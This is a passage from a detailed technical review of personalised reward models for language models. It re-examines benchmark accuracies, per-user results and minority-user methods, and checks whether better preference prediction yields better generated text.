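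Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation but give no figures for it. The last row applies their definition to the single model's accuracy at the largest sample. For TL;DR, the ceiling is 90%, because Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to be higher.

The disagreement rate depends on how many users a data set has. If every user independently departed from a common opinion on 10% of pairs, the rate would be 41% with five users and 57% with eight. The number of dissenters needed to pass the 30% threshold and make a pair highly controversial also varies, from two among five users to three among eight. So the figures for TL;DR and Personal-LLM are not strictly comparable.

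Even so, the table shows different patterns of disagreement in Personal-LLM and TL;DR. In Personal-LLM, 87% of pairs produce some disagreement but only 16% are highly controversial, so on the remaining 71% one or two users disagree with all the rest. Much of this disagreement comes from a single user who matches the majority vote only a third of the time. In TL;DR, more than half of the pairs with any disagreement split users three to two.

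The room for personalisation also includes ordinary prediction errors, which a better shared model could correct without knowing who is asking. A single model gives everyone the same verdict, so the best it can do on any pair is side with the majority. On TL;DR, all five annotators agree on 51% of pairs, four agree on 22%, and three on 27%. Always siding with the majority would therefore be right 51 + 0.8 × 22 + 0.6 × 27 ≈ 85% of the time. The single model that Dong and colleagues trained reached 64%. Only about 5 of its 26 points of room depend on knowing the user, and the rest are ordinary prediction errors.

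### What the eight methods scored

Two of the eight methods don't personalise. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is the single reward model trained on everyone's pairs. The other six are the designs described in the previous section, plus retrieval. Retrieval finds the user's three past pairs whose prompts are most similar to the new prompt, gives them to the language model, and asks it which of the two new replies the user would prefer.

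The table gives average preference accuracy at the largest sample, which was 50,000 pairs for P-SOUPS, 100,000 for Personal-LLM and 35,000 for TL;DR.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| One model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Variational preference learning | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimisation | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| User label in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
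| Retrieval | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Single reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |

The user embedding method performed best on all three data sets. It beat the single model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR, so its lead was larger where users disagreed more. Dong and colleagues conclude that gains strongly correlate with the room for personalisation. This conclusion rests on only three data sets, but a comparison with the best that a single model could achieve supports it. The estimates below assume that every user judged every pair.

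| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy for a single model | 51–59% | 74–85% | 85% |
| Points that only personalisation could add | 41–49 | 15–26 | about 5 |
| Points that the user embedding added | 37 | 14 | 4 |

The share of highly controversial pairs predicts the gain less well. This share is higher on TL;DR than on Personal-LLM, yet the gain on TL;DR is much smaller. A personal model can easily learn the preferences of one user who always disagrees with the others in the same way, but learning is harder when users are closely split and might choose differently on another day.

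There is some reason to doubt the 4-point gain on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues report no error ranges, and the existing reward model scored 65% with no further training, above the single model and every personalised design except the user embedding. A developer whose users resembled these five annotators could have kept the existing model and scored about 3 points lower than with the user embedding.

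The ranking of the methods depends on sample size, and the effect differs between data sets. With 1,000 pairs from P-SOUPS, one model per user scored 74% and the user embedding 55%. With 10,000 pairs, the user embedding scored 83% and one model per user 79%. When users want opposite things, other people's choices distort a shared network's predictions until it has learned to tell the users apart. On TL;DR with 1,000 pairs, the single model for all users scored 59%, against 57% for the user embedding and 56% for one model per user. Those users mostly agree, so splitting up a small sample did more harm than pooling it.

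With enough data, a shared model with user embeddings beat separate models for each user on every data set, by 6 points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR and by 2 on Personal-LLM. Variational preference learning did no better than the single model on Personal-LLM or TL;DR. Retrieval stayed near chance on every data set. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limited ability of a 7-billion-parameter model to infer a person's taste from a few examples, so the result has little bearing on much stronger models.

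These figures are all averages, which hide large differences between users, and they measure only how well a model predicts choices. The same study found that tuning to individual preferences could also weaken safety.

### Where the 36% comes from

The abstract reports performance differences of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree, but it doesn't name the two methods compared. On P-SOUPS, the user embedding scored 86% and the user label 50%, a gap of 36 points that matches the abstract's figure. The user embedding led the single model by 37 points and retrieval by 38.

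The 36% is the gap in percentage points between a personalisation method that worked and one that did not, rather than the gain over a single model for all users. The two gaps are nearly equal here because the user-label method and the single model both scored at about chance. The relative improvement from 50% to 86% would be 72%. The 36% also comes from the data set with the most disagreement. On the only data set with human choices, the best method scored 4 points above the single model.

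### How far these users resemble people

The main limit, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge, is that P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are synthetic and their users are perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Questionnaire designers usually accept a scale with a reliability score between 0.7 and 0.9. People's answers are less stable when they care little about the subject or when the two options barely differ, and many pairs of chatbot replies meet both conditions.

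Dong and colleagues describe eight combinations of preferences in P-SOUPS but list six users, the same as the number of individual preferences, two opposite ones on each of three dimensions. If each user had an exact opposite among the others, every pair of responses would split them three to three, and no single model could do better than chance. The data set comes close to this, so it is useful for testing whether a method can represent users with opposite preferences, but it is a poor guide to how often an assistant will meet such users.

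Personal-LLM is more natural, since its disagreement comes from separately trained reward models. But those models are fixed functions of the text, so another reward model of a similar type can learn to imitate them closely. People's choices also depend on mood, attention and knowledge that isn't in the conversation, so a model probably can't reach the 88% seen on Personal-LLM for most real users, however much data they supply.

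Nobody knows how much of the disagreement in TL;DR comes from differences in taste. Five annotators with identical tastes could match the real annotators' disagreement rate of 49%, and their 27% of pairs that are highly controversial. They would do so if they found the two summaries equally good on 42% of pairs and tossed a coin, then agreed on the rest except for each making a mistake on one judgement in 28. Personalisation could do nothing for this group. To tell taste from indecision, researchers would have to show the same people the same pairs again, and preference data sets rarely include such repeats.

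The effect of disagreement is easier to isolate within one data set, where the subject matter and the replies stay the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Personal-LLM data. It creates new simulated users by blending the original reward models, and a parameter with three settings controls how diverse the users are. The paper's method outperformed the rival personalised methods and the single model throughout the tests, which also included TL;DR and the PRISM conversations.

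The method makes some allowance for people with mixed tastes. Like other designs with shared features, it gives each user a weight for every feature, but it also computes how much the features conflict on the pair in question. If μ is the weighted average of the feature differences between the two replies and s² is their weighted variance, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first reply is

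σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose reply A beats B by 2 on brevity and loses by 2 on detail, and a user puts 75% of the weight on brevity and 25% on detail. Then μ is 1 and s² is 3, and the formula gives a 66% chance that the user prefers A, compared with 73% under the ordinary formula. For a user who cares only about brevity, s² is zero and the two formulas agree. The model therefore makes less confident predictions for users whose own preferences conflict, but these predictions don't show whether such a user would make the same choice twice.

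### Why shared features need diverse users

Disagreement also affects how well a system can learn, at least when it gives each reply the score w_u · φ, where φ is a set of shared features and w_u is the user's personal weights. Kang set out to prove that diversity among users is both necessary and sufficient for learning the features efficiently. Kang was responding to conflicting evidence, as some papers report clear gains from personalisation, while a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues found that a single model for all users often does as well or better.

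Kang judges a model by its regret, which is the user's true reward for the reply that suits them best minus their true reward for the reply the model ranks first. Learning is efficient if it meets two standards. When the model learns from live users, its total regret must stay below a fixed limit however long it runs. When it learns from a fixed data set, the number of comparisons needed to bring regret below ε must grow only with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in regret requires the same number of extra comparisons.

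The diversity condition requires that any error in the features that would change some user's best reply also measurably changes someone's scores. Suppose an alternative version of the features would lead the model to recommend the wrong reply to some users, and let g be the difference between the alternative and true features for a given reply. Switching to the alternative changes user u's score for that reply by w_u · g. For every alternative that has nearly the same user weights and causes non-negligible regret, the average of (w_u · g)² over users and replies must stay above some positive minimum.

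In the earlier case, every user has a weight of 1 on brevity and 0.2 on detail. A rival that adds 1 to a reply's detail feature and subtracts 0.2 from its brevity feature changes each score by 1 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, so the error can't be detected from anyone's choices. If a user with weights of 0.2 and 1 joins, the same error changes that user's score by 0.96. Kang proves that the condition holds whenever the users' weights span every dimension of the features. With six features, the group must include six users, none of whose weights are a combination of the other five's.

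When the condition holds, a greedy procedure is enough. The system samples several replies from its current model, records which one the user picks, refits the features and all the weights to the whole history, and repeats. It never has to show replies just to learn from them. Each reply's probability stays within a fixed factor of its probability under the starting model, so every round gives information about the alternatives. The chance that the refitted model still makes a serious mistake falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the total regret is finite.

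When the condition fails, there are two possible truths under which users make almost the same choices but have different best replies. Any learner in a broad class will be wrong under one of them for a long time, so its regret grows logarithmically. The penalty is mild because the logarithm of the number of rounds only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

However, the case of growing regret never arises under the paper's own assumptions. Besides the clear margin between each user's best reply and the next, Kang assumes that the possible models form a closed and bounded family. In the part on fixed data sets, a lemma shows from these assumptions alone that any model with nonzero regret also predicts users' choices worse by at least a fixed amount. Another theorem proves that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition, so the condition holds whenever the assumptions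 do.

The theorem does not establish that diversity is necessary for the users a system already has, because regret counts only the users who supply the data. In the example, if they all have weights of 1 and 0.2, the system never learns to separate brevity from detail, but the combination it does learn still ranks their replies correctly. The error would hurt only newcomers, and the theorem covers a fixed set of users. Newcomers are still a good reason to recruit diverse annotators, and Kang points to similar results on transfer learning, where a system reuses what it learned on some tasks for others.

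Kang's simulation covers only a case where the condition holds. It has ten users, ten features and 400,000 rounds, and was run once for each of three settings of how strongly the learned scores steer the replies. Total regret flattened out in all three runs, as the theorem predicts. But even in the quickest run, the last mistake came at round 102,781, after roughly 10,000 comparisons per user. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM had 5.7 conversations each on average, so no real user is likely to reach the stage that the guarantee covers.

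### Judging for a user the model knows nothing about

Newer tests are designed around preferences that differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) contains 2,830 preference pairs built from questions people had asked about the arts, personal life and society. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of about five points that this user wants the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, one to cover these points and one to avoid them. A reward model gets a pair right when it rates the first answer higher.

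Human annotators then scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the users' own criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both preferred and rejected answers scored above 4 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers in each pair differ mainly in personal fit.

No model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72% on the arts, 76% on personal life and just under 76% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. Some small reward models did about as well as these commercial systems. One with 7 billion parameters reached 75% on society, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored lower than it in all three areas.

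The main test withheld the users' profiles, so the models had to choose between two good answers without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues present the results as evidence that current reward models struggle with personalisation, but the scores measure how well general judgement does without personal information, which is surprisingly well. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between personal criteria and ordinary good advice. For example, a worker who asks about a problem at the office may want help talking to a supervisor, which most people would recommend anyway.

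Two details of how the data were constructed probably raised the scores as well. The preferred answers scored higher on general quality, by 0.3 to 0.7 points out of 5 depending on the measure and the subject, so a model that chose on quality alone would beat chance. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. That accounts for a good part of the gap between 50% and 76%, although Ma and colleagues take it as a sign that style cannot explain the results.

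Given the user's actual list of criteria, Gemini-3-Flash reached 98% to 99% accuracy. This is a measured ceiling, which TL;DR lacks, and it means that knowing the user's criteria raised this model's accuracy by 23 to 25 points. That estimate is generous because the same model wrote the answers to fit or avoid those criteria, and no user chose between them.

It was much harder to get that value from a realistic profile. Adding ten of the user's past posts to the input of general reward models lowered their accuracy, because they hadn't been trained on such input. Training a separate model to predict a list of criteria from the posts recovered the loss and often brought a small improvement. Ma and colleagues also trained reward models with and without profiles. With an 8-billion-parameter base, profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 7 points, but the results were mixed with a smaller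 base that was already more accurate. The highest score among all these trained models was 71%, from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that received no profile.

### How much real users disagree

The Personalized RewardBench data cannot show how often people disagree, because no two of its users judged the same pair. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on real users. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site pools the votes into one ranking of models. Of the 13,383 visitors, 115 had voted at least 25 times. The paper computes a separate ranking for each of these 115 and compares it with the pooled ranking.

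Gârbacea and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how closely each user's ranking matched the overall ranking. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result depended heavily on how votes were turned into a ranking. With Elo ratings, which shift a little after every vote, the average correlation was 0.43, and 70% of users fell below 0.5. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users fell below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

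The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 cannot come from users' tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry formula is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is also more sensitive to small samples. If a user saw a model in only two comparisons and it won both, its best-fitting score is infinite unless the software imposes a limit. Elo ratings start equal and move in small steps, so a few lucky wins change them much less.

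The samples are small. The average user in the study asked 59 questions, so each of the 20 models in the ranking came up about six times. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a user whose taste matched the average exactly would still show a correlation of only about 0.6 with the average ranking. This calculation is rough and the 15-point spread is assumed, but it suggests that chance explains a good part of the shortfall even under Elo. A better test would compare each user's ranking with one made from the same number of votes drawn at random from many users, and count only the extra divergence as personal.

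Real differences between these rankings need not mean that users disagree about replies, because each visitor asked their own questions. Someone who mostly asks for code will rank models differently from someone who asks for poems, even if the two would agree on every pair of answers. Gârbacea and colleagues found that users differ widely in topics and writing style, and that these features help to predict which models a person will favour. A single reward model already receives the prompt as input, so it can handle these differences without knowing anything about the user.

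## Whether a better preference model gives better answers

So far, the gains from personalisation have been in preference accuracy, but users see only the replies that the system writes with the help of the reward model's scores. A reward model that can pick the better of two finished replies may be little use for writing a new one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested how far better preference accuracy leads to better replies. They argue that tuning a copy of the language model for every user costs too much at scale, so they used reward-guided decoding, which adds the personalised reward model's score to the language model's log-probability for each candidate token.

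### Three measures of one system

Preference accuracy tests the reward model alone, on finished replies. Rezk and colleagues add policy accuracy, which tests the score that guides the writing ("policy" is the field's word for the language model that produces the text). For a reply y of n tokens, that score is

s(y) = Σ [ln P₀(y_t | the text before it) + β · r(x, y₁…y_t, u)], summed over t = 1 to n

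P₀ is the language model's probability for each token, r is user u's score for the text up to that token, and β is the weight on the reward. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which s is higher for the reply the user preferred, so this test still doesn't require the system to generate any text.

The last measure compares the text the system generates with what the user wrote, mainly by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Suppose a researcher titled a paper "Learning to rank with noisy labels" and the system proposes "Ranking from noisy labels". The titles have six and four words and share two, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 2 / (6 + 4) = 40%.

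Adding a constant to every reward score can also change policy accuracy. Adding 1 doesn't affect the text the system writes, because all candidates for the next token gain equally. But s adds up a score for every token, so at β = 1 a 30-token reply gains 30 and a 20-token reply gains 20, and the longer reply may then score higher than the shorter one. This may explain some of the mismatch between the two accuracies.

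### Results on TL;DR and PRISM

Rezk and colleagues used a version of the TL;DR summaries with simple two-way preferences about style. They trained on ten users with about 2,100 pairs each and tested on 31 others. A baseline with a small network for each user reached 77% preference accuracy but 50% to 55% policy accuracy, depending on the size of the language model. The single reward model reached 74% preference accuracy and about 60% policy accuracy. The language model without a reward ranked 62% to 65% of pairs correctly, so most of the reward models made its ranking worse. This comparison is inexact because they averaged over tokens instead of summing when they tested the language model without a reward.

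LoRe, which gives each user weights on shared features, was the exception, with 83% preference accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. Its policy accuracy was the same with all three language models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so the reward term probably outweighed the language model's probabilities almost entirely. That is enough to rank pairs well, but the resulting text could still be poor, and the TL;DR results didn't test text quality.

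Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. The τ between preference accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 to 0.09 with the larger two. A τ of 0.08 means that when two methods are compared, the one with higher preference accuracy also has higher policy accuracy 54% of the time. However, only eight methods have both figures, and two random rankings of eight items typically give a τ about 0.3 above or below zero. Eight methods are therefore too few to distinguish a moderate link from none, though a developer could hardly rely on either.

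PRISM is a harder test because real people made the choices and each training user supplied only about 22 pairs. The single reward model scored 77.9%, and the best personalised method, PReF, scored 74.3%. To save computation, these figures use one test pair for each of 139 users, so the gap is only five pairs. The scores on all the test pairs, 64.5% for the single model and 62.7% for PReF, are a better guide. On policy accuracy, variational preference learning led with the two smaller language models and the single model led with the two larger ones, by at most 2 points in each case.

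These results contradict published gains on the same data set. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on their filled-in version of PRISM. Rezk and colleagues found that this version has exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs, while the real conversations yield about 27,000 pairs. They also point to a known fault in how LoRe's released code prepares PRISM, which prevents the code from reproducing the published results.

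### Writing titles for the user

Neither TL;DR nor PRISM contains the reply a user would have written. Rezk and colleagues built a dataset that does, Pref-LaMP, from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The preferred reply is the title the author wrote, and the rejected one is the title of a different paper on a similar subject. The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters, guided by reward models with half a billion parameters.

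| Method | Preference accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85% | 69% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 66% | 71% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51% | 70% | 45.8 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85% | 67% | 41.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 44% | 68% | 37.6 |
| Language model alone | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 75% | 47.4 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

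The single reward model and LoRe are 19 points apart in preference accuracy, yet their ROUGE-1 scores differ by at most 0.03 across the four language model sizes. This is probably because neither reward model had much effect on the titles. The researchers chose β by a formula that combined ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, which may have produced a weight so low that the language model wrote nearly the same titles with either reward model. Where a reward model did change the titles noticeably, they usually got worse. The experiment therefore shows that these reward models barely helped with writing, but it is weaker evidence about what an effective one would do.

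Earlier work often guided a language model with a reward model and then judged the output with the same reward model, which would have hidden the failure. By that test, the single reward model beat the unaided language model on 99.9% of titles, although ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point at 7 billion parameters. GenARM, a reward model designed to score token by token, won 99.8% of the time, though its titles were slightly further from the authors' own.

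Putting eight of the user's past preference pairs in the prompt scored about 3 points higher than any reward model when the system picked the pairs most similar to the new abstract. If both titles have ten words, 3 points means about one more matching word in every three titles. In a model with half a billion parameters, the examples did slightly worse than no personalisation, and they did better than the reward models only from 3 billion parameters. This trend suggests that examples would also work better in the far larger models behind current assistants, though these experiments don't show by how much.

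Writing titles is a poor test of most of what people ask an assistant to do. The abstract largely determines the title, and a model can reject another paper's title by its subject alone, which is probably why the single reward model scored 85% without knowing the user. The 20-point differences in preference accuracy are therefore a weak measure of how well each method captures taste. Word overlap also penalises good titles that are worded differently from the original. Past papers on a similar subject supply technical vocabulary as well as the author's style, and a comparison with examples from another researcher in the same field would separate the two.

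### Why steering is harder than ranking

An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the end of a finished reply, but guided decoding uses it to score unfinished replies. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven base models. These reward models picked the preferred reply 84% to 94% of the time when given the whole text, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the score typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next. At β = 1, a 3-point difference multiplies a token's odds by about 20, so noise of that size can outweigh the language model's own probabilities. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, found that after 50 tokens the scores favoured the preferred reply in only 60% of pairs.

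Some of this drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because the first halves of two replies often don't show which will turn out better, but Nikulkov showed that much of it can be avoided. He added two penalties to the usual training loss, one for the gap between the score at each token and the final score, and one for the gap between the scores of neighbouring tokens. Both push the score of a fragment towards the average final score of replies that begin that way, which is what guided decoding needs. Accuracy from the first half rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy on finished replies barely changed. These were general reward models, but personal ones trained with the usual loss should have the same weakness.

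Steering in larger steps may also help. In a test on 50 prompts in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after one block of text to 0.97 after three, but most of the reply may already be fixed by then. The difficulty of scoring partial text cannot be the whole explanation, because GenARM learns token by token and still did not improve the titles.

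Guided decoding searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, whereas accuracy is measured on fixed test pairs. Suppose two reward models each get 80% of pairs right, but one errs only on near ties and the other gives very high scores to any title with a colon. Guided decoding with the second would fill the titles with colons. In a synthetic test without personalisation, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that measures which give extra weight to harmful errors predict that quality better.

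### Choosing among finished drafts

A reward model that picks from finished drafts never has to judge a fragment. Rezk and colleagues left this method, best-of-N, out of their tests because of the delay. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, estimate the quality of the draft it picks as

μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the drafts' quality, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. More drafts help only if ρ is above zero, and if it is negative they do harm. A reward model can reject the wrong paper's title every time and still have a ρ near zero among thirty titles for the right paper. On the title data from which Pref-LaMP derives, a pooled reward model did pick no better than chance, and on 46% of queries its scores ran opposite to quality.

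Separate models for each user had a higher average correlation there, 0.37 against 0.24, but on product reviews they gave almost constant scores for a quarter of users. Zhang and He therefore trained each user's model to predict its own uncertainty, which reduces the influence of examples it cannot predict. With 30 drafts to choose from, this closed 51% to 84% of the gap to a perfect pick. They tested only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each data set, so the result may not hold for people who have written little.

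Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, used the same small ranking model to steer a single draft and to choose among several. They trained it to predict how much a draft overlaps with the user's own text. Choosing from 64 drafts beat general reward models on all nine data sets. Steering a single draft worked about as well as choosing from two to four drafts on titles and long answers, and less well on product recommendations. They conclude that good personal drafts already exist and that finding them is the bottleneck.

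However, the perfect pick they aim at is partly luck. Two standard overlap measures agreed on the best of 64 drafts in only 12% to 37% of cases, so some of the "best" drafts just happened to share words with the user's text. On the product recommendations, Ma, Zhang and Zhao also gave each user another user's fitted parameters or examples, and the scores barely changed. The language model already had the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote the drafts, so the drafts were already personalised and the ranking model mostly added better general judgement.

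### What accuracy gains elsewhere are worth

Rezk and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better answers when a preference model improves by only a few points, such as the 4 points Dong and colleagues gained on TL;DR. A very large gain on users with opposite preferences, such as the 37 points Dong and colleagues gained on synthetic users, may lead to better answers, at least by the score that guides the writing, as LoRe's gain did on TL;DR.

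Some benchmarks may predict the quality of generated text better than others. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy and then by the quality of the text they helped to produce. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with only six models, random rankings would typically give a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero, so these results could be due to chance.

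Automatic judges are also a weak point. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between trained reward models and human ratings of personalised replies. Strong language models used as judges did about as well as the reward models. Trained annotators agreed only moderately, so the best judge is the user the reply is for.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries talk to four models, two years after the original study, without knowing which was which. The models were an ordinary Llama model, one further trained on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, one whose further training also fitted an embedding for each user, and one with a description of the user in its prompt. Participants preferred both further-trained models to the other two, but the personal embeddings added only a marginal gain over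 the pooled training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training already picks up some individual taste, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions.

Their finding on prompts does not necessarily contradict that of Rezk and colleagues, because the prompts they tested held demographic details or a summary of the user's preferences, not examples of past choices. The further training also changed the model's weights directly, rather than using a reward model to steer each word. The two studies agree on the value of personal parameters. With a few dozen choices per person, a personalised model has to beat the baseline of a model trained on everyone's choices.

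## Which users gain and which lose

Dong and colleagues published accuracies for each of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM as well as the averages, and the per-user figures show which users lose out even when the average is good.

### The best average and the worst-off user

The single reward model predicts the eight users' choices with an average accuracy of 72%. Its accuracy is 73% to 86% for users 1 to 6, 58% for user 7 and 35% for user 8, the minority user, whose choices match the majority vote only 33% of the time. Reversing all its predictions for user 8 would raise its accuracy for that user to 65%.

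| Method | Average of the eight users | User 8 | Worst-off user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | 84% | 57% | 57% (user 8) |
| One model per user | 81% | 71% | 71% (user 8) |
| User label in the prompt | 73% | 36% | 36% (user 8) |
| Group preference optimisation | 72% | 81% | 46% (user 2) |
| Single reward model | 72% | 35% | 35% (user 8) |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 40% | 40% (user 8) |
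| Retrieval | 49% | 60% | 33% (user 6) |

The user embedding has the best average score, but its score for user 8 is 14 points lower than a separate model's. Separate models are much better if only the worst-off user's score counts, as in max-min training. The embedding probably does worse for user 8 because the other seven users supply most of the training pairs for the shared network.

Separate models also make some users worse off than the single model trained on everyone's pairs. Accuracy falls from 82% to 80% for user 2 and from 82% to 77% for user 3. The pooled data already suited these two, so they lose the benefit of other people's pairs and gain little from having their own model. Users 6 and 7 gain about 15 points each, and user 8 gains 36. With the user embedding, no one does worse than under the single model; user 5 gains nothing and user 7 gains 30 points. Dong and colleagues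 write that both methods improve accuracy for all eight users, which is true compared with the existing reward model but not compared with the single model.

Training on the users' pooled choices raised average accuracy by 10 points over the existing reward model, but lowered it from 61% to 58% for user 7 and from 40% to 35% for user 8, even though their choices were in the training data.

Group preference optimisation, which infers a user's taste from a handful of past choices, is the best method for user 8. But it scores 46% for user 2 and 49% for user 7, both worse than chance, while the single model scores 82% for user 2. Dong and colleagues don't explain why. The user a personalised method serves worst is not always the one with unusual tastes, so a developer who checked only the known minority would miss the problem for user 2.

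These figures come from one set of eight simulated users. Dong and colleagues don't give the sample size for these figures, but the averages are closest to those from their runs with 10,000 pairs, and more data might narrow the gaps. The table leaves out variational preference learning because its published accuracies are identical to the single model's for all eight users. Either the method's predictions didn't depend on the user, or the published row was copied by mistake.

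### Minorities who supply little data

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied users who each supply only 20 preference pairs. They simulated 100 new users from the Personal-LLM reward models and treated the 15% whose choices agreed least with other users' choices as the minority. In a second data set, DSP, each of 500 simulated users wants one of five styles of answer. Of these users, 85% want an academic or business style, and 5% want each of the other three.

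| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| Variational preference learning | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| User embedding | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Extra weight on minority pairs | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

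Majority users get about the same accuracy from every method, so nearly all the difference between methods is in accuracy for minority users. On Personal-LLM, two of the three methods designed for personalisation did worse than the single model for minority users. Group preference optimisation did worst of all, although it had been the best method for user 8, so its success there does not carry over to small samples. It has to learn from the training users how to interpret people's choices, and 2,000 pairs in total may be too few for that.

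Users with common tastes get more accurate predictions even under the better methods. On Personal-LLM, the single model's accuracy for a user rose by 7.7 points for every 10-point rise in the share of other users who agreed with them. The user embedding cut this to 5.2 points, and PAFO cut it to 4.2.

PAFO aims for a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some groups and harms none. It has three stages:

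1. Train one personalised reward model on everyone's pairs. The majority dominates these, so this model becomes the majority's specialist.
2. Train a copy of it further on each minority group's pairs, which gives one specialist per group.
3. Train a final model on everyone's pairs again, with two targets: the user's actual choice, and the probability that the specialist for that user's group assigned to it.

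Only the final model is deployed. It scores replies using the user's ID and some of their past choices, so nobody has to know the user's group at that point.

PAFO gains little over the much simpler method of giving the minority extra weight. On Personal-LLM, its lead was 1.7 points, which is five test pairs out of 300. The evidence from DSP is better, with a lead of 1.7 points on 1,500 minority pairs and 2.3 points for the majority. The minority specialists reached 87% and 83% on the two data sets, well above the final model, but their accuracy for the majority fell to 74% and 49%. Serving everyone with one model still lowers the minority's accuracy by about 10 points. PAFO also requires knowing who is in the minority during training. Zhao, Ni and colleagues identified the minority by having every simulated user judge the same pairs, but real data sets rarely have that kind of overlap.

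### Users who have only just arrived

Dong and colleagues tested personalisation for new users on Personal-LLM, with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs per user. Separate models trained on each user's full data set the ceiling at 85% accuracy. Group preference optimisation reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100.

Of the two stopgaps, borrowing a similar user's model scored 73% with 30 pairs and 75% with 300, while tuning the single model further scored 71% and 72%. The single model scored 74% without further tuning.

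The same method stayed at chance on P-SOUPS, so its success doesn't extend to users with opposite tastes. The 83% for newcomers is an average that Dong and colleagues did not break down, so a newcomer like user 2 might get far less.

### Telling the model who the user is

A user can also get worse answers because of who they are, whatever their tastes. This can happen without a personal reward model, through personal context, which is what the system knows about the user when it answers, such as a profile or a stored memory. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots (2024)* defines first-person fairness as fairness towards a chatbot's user, as distinct from fairness towards people the chatbot assesses, such as job applicants. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

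Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) ran an early test in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*. They added one sentence about the user, such as "I am a Muslim person", to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The sentences covered 31 identities across age, religion, gender, race, disability, sexuality and politics. They measured accuracy on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming, and scored safety as 100 minus the harmful-answer rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

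Their bias score measures how far results spread across identities:

PB = √(average over identities of [(accuracy − mean accuracy)² + (safety − mean safety)²])

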